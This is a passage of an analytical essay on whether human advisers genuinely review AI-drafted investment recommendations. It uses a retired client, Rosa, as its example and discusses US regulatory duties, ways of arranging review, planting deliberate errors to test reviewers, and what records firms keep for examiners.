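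Lo was talking about chatbots that people consult on their own, whose makers owe them no such duty. Rosa's firm has that duty, as a robo-adviser does, so she has somebody to hold responsible even without an individual's signature. Lo also thinks that AI with the right guardrails could meet the fiduciary standard within about five years, according to InvestmentNews' *MIT's Andrew Lo sees AI ready to run your money* (2025).

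Individual liability can protect clients in advance, because an adviser who could lose his licence has a reason to review recommendations carefully. If he signs them unread, the firm has someone to blame, but Rosa gets little protection. Fear of blame may even make him more likely to defer to the tool, because a bad result after an override is visibly his mistake, while a bad draft he approved can be blamed on the software. For the threat of losing a licence to protect clients, regulators would have to penalise careless approvals at least as readily as mistaken overrides.

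### A client who wants a person

Clients, especially older ones, say they want human judgement. IBTimes UK cites a February 2026 report by Cerulli Associates in which 38% of affluent investors were at least somewhat comfortable with AI in financial services, but only 16% of those aged 70 and over. Revell (2026), in *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools*, reports on a Gallup study in which 18% of Americans used AI tools for financial guidance and most still trusted human advisers with major decisions.

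A defender of deference could respond that an adviser's signature might be useful even without a real review, because believing that a person was involved could make nervous clients more willing to accept good advice. In the German experiment, where the AI and the banker gave identical advice on a loan, customers followed it 79% of the time if they believed a banker had taken part and 68% if they believed it came from AI alone.

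But the bankers had assessed every loan, so those customers' trust was based on a real review. To get the same effect from unread approvals, a firm would have to let clients believe that an adviser had reviewed the recommendations. If the firm asked Rosa to agree to this, she would learn that the approvals were unread, and they would no longer have that effect on her.

An adviser can honestly sell a service in which he defers to software. In a Northwestern Mutual study that IBTimes UK also cites, nearly half of investors wanted a human adviser who understands AI and uses it as a tool. An adviser could tell such clients that he follows the software on ordinary portfolios unless he has relevant information that the software lacks, and that he spends the time he saves talking to them. Many might think that well worth paying for. But he would have to look at each draft recommendation to keep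 his promise, because otherwise he can't know whether he has something to add.

### Two advisers who never change a draft

Suppose an adviser signs an AI tool's drafts without reading them, and the tool never errs, which would require it to have information about Rosa's phone call. All his clients get excellent advice, so it seems pedantic to object that he doesn't read the drafts.

Whether the adviser has behaved well depends on why he signs the tool's recommendations. If he has studied its results over thousands of similar cases and found no mistakes, he has a good reason to trust it, much as he trusts a bond calculator. Reg BI would still require a broker's representative to understand the product, but he would not be indifferent to his clients. If he has never asked about the tool's record, he would have signed a bad tool's recommendations just as readily, and his clients get good advice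 only because their firm happened to choose a good tool.

Suppose another adviser carefully reads 3,000 drafts in a year and changes none of them. His log and his clients' portfolios are identical to those of the adviser who signs without reading. If the tool was right every time, he did what a good adviser should do, and his clients had the protection of someone who would have stopped a bad draft, although they never needed it. If the tool was wrong in 4% of cases, he approved about 120 bad drafts. He was sincere, but the duty of care also requires skill, and his review did not protect the clients who received those drafts.

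Advice is good when it suits the client. An adviser is faithful when he bases his approval on the client's interest, so that he would have refused if the advice had been bad for her and he could reasonably have known it. Faithful advisers will sometimes give bad advice, and a faithless adviser can give good advice through luck or good software.

The argument for deference depends on reading the duty to serve the client's interest as a duty to give her the best result on average. The legal duty is closer to faithfulness, because whether an adviser meets it depends on his grounds for the advice, whatever the result. Average results still matter, because an adviser who knows that his changes to the tool's recommendations usually do harm, and makes them anyway, isn't serving his clients faithfully.

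Deferring can therefore be the faithful choice. The adviser needs evidence that the tool does well on this kind of draft, a fair idea of which facts it used, and a close enough look to notice whether he knows anything relevant that it didn't use. For a $500 move between index funds, that look might take ten seconds. For Rosa's $200,000, he would have had to ask himself what she had last told him about her plans, and the rest of the review would have followed from that. On drafts where the tool has every relevant fact and his changes would only make the advice worse, the evidence supports taking his name off the advice and telling the client that software produced it.

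## How firms arrange and prove review

A firm that keeps the adviser's name on the advice has to arrange for the adviser to review it. Rosa's adviser chose how long to spend on each draft, but his firm assigned him 60 of them, and US law places separate duties on the firm for how it arranges review. The firm can breach those duties even if every client received good advice.

### The firm's duties

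Under Reg BI's compliance obligation, a broker-dealer must write procedures that can reasonably be expected to keep it within the rule, and must keep them in place and enforce them. If a tool drafts the recommendations, the procedures have to cover the steps between draft and approval, including who may approve which products, what they must check before approving and where rejected drafts go. Enforcement is the hard part, because a requirement to check every draft against the client's file does little good if the firm gives advisers only 90 seconds for each.

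FINRA's Rule 3110 requires brokerages to have a supervisory system in which a registered principal reviews the firm's transactions and records the review in writing. The adviser's own approval doesn't count as this review because the rule generally bars people from supervising their own work, so the brokerage needs a second person to do it. The principal doesn't have to study every trade, because the rule's official commentary allows a risk-based system that focuses on the trades most likely to break the rules.

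Investment advisory firms have more freedom. Rule 206(4)-7 under the Advisers Act requires firms registered with the SEC to adopt written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, review those policies at least once a year and put a chief compliance officer in charge of them. It doesn't require a supervisor to look at individual trades, so a firm may rely on a single reviewer if it can explain how it would notice if that person stopped reviewing.

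Firms must also keep records. A broker-dealer must keep the information it collects from and gives to a retail customer under Reg BI, and an investment adviser must keep its written communications about recommendations. AI output can fall under these rules too. According to *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025), a chatbot's answers may count as correspondence or retail communications, depending on who receives them. But brokers generally don't have to write down why a recommendation was in the customer's best interest. When the SEC adopted Reg BI, it only encouraged them to consider doing so in harder cases, such as complex products. Rosa's firm could lawfully keep no record of her adviser's reasons, but it would then have little to show an examiner who asked for them.

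### What the regulators have said about AI

None of these rules mentions AI. FINRA reminded brokers in Regulatory Notice 24-09, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. It expects a firm to evaluate a generative AI tool before using it, and the rules cover a vendor's tool as well as the firm's own, including AI features inside software the firm already has. For example, a vendor could add recommendations to a client-records program in a routine update, leaving the firm with an AI tool that nobody had evaluated.

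FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its annual oversight report issued in December 2025, lists practices that firms may want to consider, including storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version was in use and when, and "human-in-the-loop review of model outputs" with regular checks for errors or bias. For AI agents, it suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop. In January 2026, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, added in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents lack the tacit knowledge human employees have. Rosa's phone call is a good example, because the only record of it was her adviser's memory.

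FINRA published its next report on December 7, 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The suggested safeguards for AI agents include keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, logging their activity in detail, and deciding who can shut them down. If a firm follows this advice, a person has to approve any trade an agent proposes, so the safeguard depends on how well that person reviews it.

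The SEC's examiners set out their plans in October. For investment advisers, Almazora reports, they will check whether a product's liquidity, time horizon and costs, including exit costs, fit the client's profile. For brokers, they will look at how firms evaluate reasonably available alternatives and whether they weigh costs. An approval log containing only names and times doesn't give examiners any of this information.

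Daly, the SEC's investment management director, has encouraged the use of AI more than he has prescribed how to use it. In a speech on February 3, 2026, he said that worries about liability were slowing the adoption of AI but "should not be insurmountable", according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged open questions, including whether an AI tool's output could count as investment advice and who would be responsible for it. MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* reports that he thinks the Commission shouldn't propose rules that would quickly become irrelevant. He invited firms to suggest pilot programmes or ask for no-action relief, in which the staff agree not to recommend enforcement over a described practice. The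 Professions Cloud reports that he told advisers not to wait for guidance. A firm that follows this advice has to decide for itself what review is sufficient.

No regulator has defined a standard for real review. FINRA and the SEC don't specify how long a reviewer should spend, which documents he should open, what share of a tool's errors he should catch or what proof a firm should keep. Most of the regulators' statements on review also add nothing to the law. Notice 24-09 and Ruppert's post disclaim any new requirement, and the SEC's staff attach a similar disclaimer to their examination priorities.

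Leaving the term undefined is defensible. If FINRA set a minimum of two minutes a draft, advisers would leave each draft on the screen for two minutes, and firms would treat the number as a safe harbour. Without a definition, though, a firm may learn only from an examiner that its review was inadequate.

### What examiners ask for, and what firms have

InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) describes reports that examiners are asking how advisory firms train and supervise staff who use AI. It adds that the SEC may also request the prompts employees type, and that the agency has announced no penalties over employees' use of AI. According to a Red Oak analysis reported in FinTech Global's *SEC AI checks put firms’ governance under scrutiny*, the SEC's requests focus on AI-driven portfolio management, trading models and marketing claims. Neither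 article suggests that examiners routinely ask for evidence that people reject bad drafts. Examiners could get that evidence indirectly by asking a firm to substantiate an advertisement that promises personal review.

In a 2026 survey of investment advisers' compliance staff, 86% of firms had policies on employees' use of AI, but only 48% had formal policies for human oversight of its output and 37% had procedures for testing that output before it reached clients (Almazora (2026), in *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers*). Yet Misra (2026), in *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face — and 5 fixes*, an opinion piece for financial planners, argues that adding human oversight is often the answer to AI compliance risks.

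The gap may be smaller than it looks, because 70% of the firms restrict AI to internal use, and a firm that uses AI only to summarise research has less need to test what clients receive. But the term "internal" is imprecise. A firm could class a tool that drafts Rosa's recommendation as internal because only her adviser sees its output, even though the text reaches her a few seconds after he approves it.

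### Four ways to arrange review

Firms can have an adviser approve every draft, review only the drafts that a rule flags, study a random sample, or test the tool itself periodically. Each arrangement can catch different errors.

| Arrangement | A fact missing from one client's file | An error visible in one draft | A fault that affects many drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every draft | Yes, if the adviser knows the fact and thinks of it | Yes, if he reads the draft | Seldom, because each draft may look sensible |
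| Reviewing flagged drafts | Yes, if the flag prompts someone to ask the client | Only if a rule covers it | Only if a rule covers it |
| Sampling | Very unlikely | Only if the sample includes the draft | Usually, if the fault is common |
| Testing the tool | No | No, unless the test covers that case | Yes, if the tests cover the fault |

Approving every draft is the only arrangement that uses what the adviser remembers about each client, and it is also the most expensive to do properly. At 90 seconds each, reviewing 60 drafts a day takes an hour and a half. At 15 minutes each, which might allow time to read the fund's terms and the client's recent notes and make a short call, it takes 15 hours, or roughly a full working day for two people. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, the daily cost rises from $150 to $1,500.

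The longer review costs $25 per draft. That is 5% of a $500 switch between index funds, which no client would want to pay, but it is trivial beside Rosa's $200,000, on which a 1% fee would bring the firm $2,000 a year. If ten of the 60 drafts recommend illiquid products, the firm could spend 15 minutes on each of those and 90 seconds on each of the rest, for a total of three hours and 45 minutes.

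Flags make that division possible. A rule that stops any lock-up of more than a year for a retired client would have caught Rosa's draft, even though the software had no information about her $80,000. The flag has to identify what would make a mistake serious, so that a person can check for one. The firm should therefore attach a question to the flag, such as whether the client will need any of this money before the lock-up ends. Otherwise, a reviewer may clear the flag after rechecking the file and finding no planned withdrawals.

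FINRA's 2027 report points towards full review for private credit funds. Its examiners had found uneven supervision and vague procedures at firms selling them, and one practice it highlights is having a principal approve every customer's subscription in advance. Principals don't know the clients, though, so their approval would protect Rosa only if they asked her adviser what she had told him.

Sampling takes little work and is best at finding widespread faults. A firm that produces 60 drafts a day handles about 15,000 a year. Suppose a second person carefully studies 150 of them, chosen at random. If the tool's neglect of planned withdrawals spoils 2% of all drafts, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one spoiled draft, though the reviewer will catch the fault only by checking for withdrawals. But over the year the fault may have reached 300 clients, and the sample has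 a 1% chance of including any particular client's draft.

A firm can find that fault before any client receives a draft by testing the tool on invented clients who need their money at different times. Testing can't reveal a need that nobody entered.

Most firms would do best to test the tool before using it and after each model change, flag high-risk drafts for full review, and review a sample of the rest. A broker-dealer needs to do more, because its representative still needs their own basis for even small recommendations.

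### Planting errors

A firm can test whether an adviser is reviewing AI-drafted recommendations by sending some that contain deliberate mistakes. A colleague copies a real draft, adds a mistake and places it in the adviser's queue. If the adviser approves it, the system keeps it from reaching the client. Airports test screeners in the same way, using software that adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it.

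Suppose the firm plants 20 errors in the AI recommendations an adviser reviews, and he catches none. If he catches each error independently with probability d, the probability of missing all 20 is (1 − d)^20, which falls to 5% when d is about 13.9%. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that he catches fewer than about 14% of errors like those in the test. He may catch none, or he may catch one in ten and have missed all 20 by chance.

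Twenty planted errors are enough to expose an empty review but too few to rank competent reviewers. An adviser who catches 16 of them has a catch rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Results for a single type of product are even less certain. If five of the errors involved lock-ups and he missed all five, the firm could conclude only that he catches fewer than about 45% of such errors. A firm that worries mainly about illiquid products should plant more errors in recommendations for those products.

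To be a fair test, the planted errors must be possible to catch but not obvious. A client aged 168 is too obvious, and an adviser can't catch a wrong fee if the right one appears in no document he can open. A careful colleague with plenty of time should try to find each error first, and the firm should drop any that the colleague misses. The firm should also base the errors on the kinds of mistake the tool has actually made.

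How often a firm plants errors also matters. In a 2005 laboratory study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for an object missed about 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. A firm that plants ten errors in one day's queue will find its advisers more alert than they are on other days. Planting one flawed draft a day among 60 is closer to ordinary conditions, and at that rate it takes about a month to plant 20. Advisers should know that the firm does this but not when. If knowing makes them read more carefully all year, clients benefit, though the results will then describe advisers who know they are being tested.

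The firm also has to count the sound drafts that the adviser rejects. An adviser who rejects half of all drafts at random will catch about half the planted errors, but his review won't help his clients. If the firm estimates how often he catches errors and how often he rejects sound drafts, it can work back from his override rate to estimate how often the tool is wrong.

Rosa's kind of error is the hardest to plant because it depends on something only the adviser has heard. A staff member could pose as a new client and tell the adviser by phone about a planned withdrawal. A week later, the firm could send him a draft that ignores it. For firms that transcribe calls, an easier method is to search the transcripts for plans that never reached the client's file, then check whether the adviser approved a draft that conflicted with them. That would have found Rosa's case and would show how many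 clients like her the firm has.

### Other evidence of review

Review time per draft is the easiest evidence to collect, and it is more useful if the system also records which documents the reviewer opened. If an adviser opened the fund's terms for only one of 40 drafts recommending funds with lock-ups, that is harder to explain than an average review time of 90 seconds.

Written reasons are weaker evidence of review than they used to be. A reviewer can paste the same sentence into 60 drafts, and a language model can now write a different reason for each one. An examiner who obtained the prompts might find a request to "write a review note for each of these", which would be worse for the firm than having no notes. The prompts could also help an adviser who had asked the tool whether its advice would change if Rosa needed $80,000 next year.

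Breaking down overrides by reviewer and product can help a manager see where to look. If nine advisers each reject about 5% of the draft recommendations for lock-up products and a tenth adviser has approved all 300 of his, the firm should read some of his drafts before judging him. The product may suit his clients, or he may be phoning them before the tool produces a draft, leaving less to correct.

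The most convincing record of review is a fact that the adviser added and the tool lacked. A note such as "Needs $80,000 next year, told me by phone" takes ten seconds to type. It shows that the adviser compared the draft with his own knowledge of the client, and someone else can check it against the call. If the firm keeps both the original draft and the version it sent, as FINRA's suggestion about storing outputs would allow, anyone can see what the fact changed. Often there is nothing to add, but an adviser who has added no facts to any client's draft in a year has probably been working from the same information as the software.

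### Records in an examination

Firms may hesitate to collect any of this, because an examiner could use a test in which an adviser missed all 20 errors against them. Both the Exchange Act, which governs brokers, and the Advisers Act offer a defence against a charge of failing to supervise someone. The accused firm or supervisor must show that it had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and that it carried them out without reasonable cause to believe that people weren't complying. A firm that files away such a test result without acting on it has reasonable cause to believe that the adviser isn't complying. Two Sigma was penalised after its staff had recognised a weakness in its controls and left it in place for more than four years.

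Having no test results only partly protects a firm. It must still show that its procedures were reasonably designed, which is difficult if it never checked whether they worked. An examiner can compute review times from the log anyway. Hunter cites the law firm Proskauer's observation that examiners with AI tools "may simply find more" even if their priorities stay the same.

Some firms might run the tests through their lawyers so that the results are privileged. That can be sensible for a one-off investigation, but a firm generally can't use favourable results to prove that its reviews are real while withholding the rest of the file as confidential legal advice.

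Good test results help a firm most when they come from routine testing. Suppose a firm has planted errors in AI recommendations every quarter for two years, found that two advisers missed most of them, retrained one and moved the other off complex products. That firm can show an examiner that its review procedure works and that people enforce it, even without a perfect catch rate. Bad results can also help if the firm acts on them quickly, and a regulator will probably care more about what the firm did in the weeks after a failed test than about the score.

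If her adviser's result were none out of 20, Rosa's firm would need to do more than warn him. It would have to assume that he had read few of the drafts he approved in the months before the test. It should start with the lock-ups he approved for retired clients and phone each client to ask what she will need and when. Rosa would tell the caller about the $80,000, as she had told her adviser.
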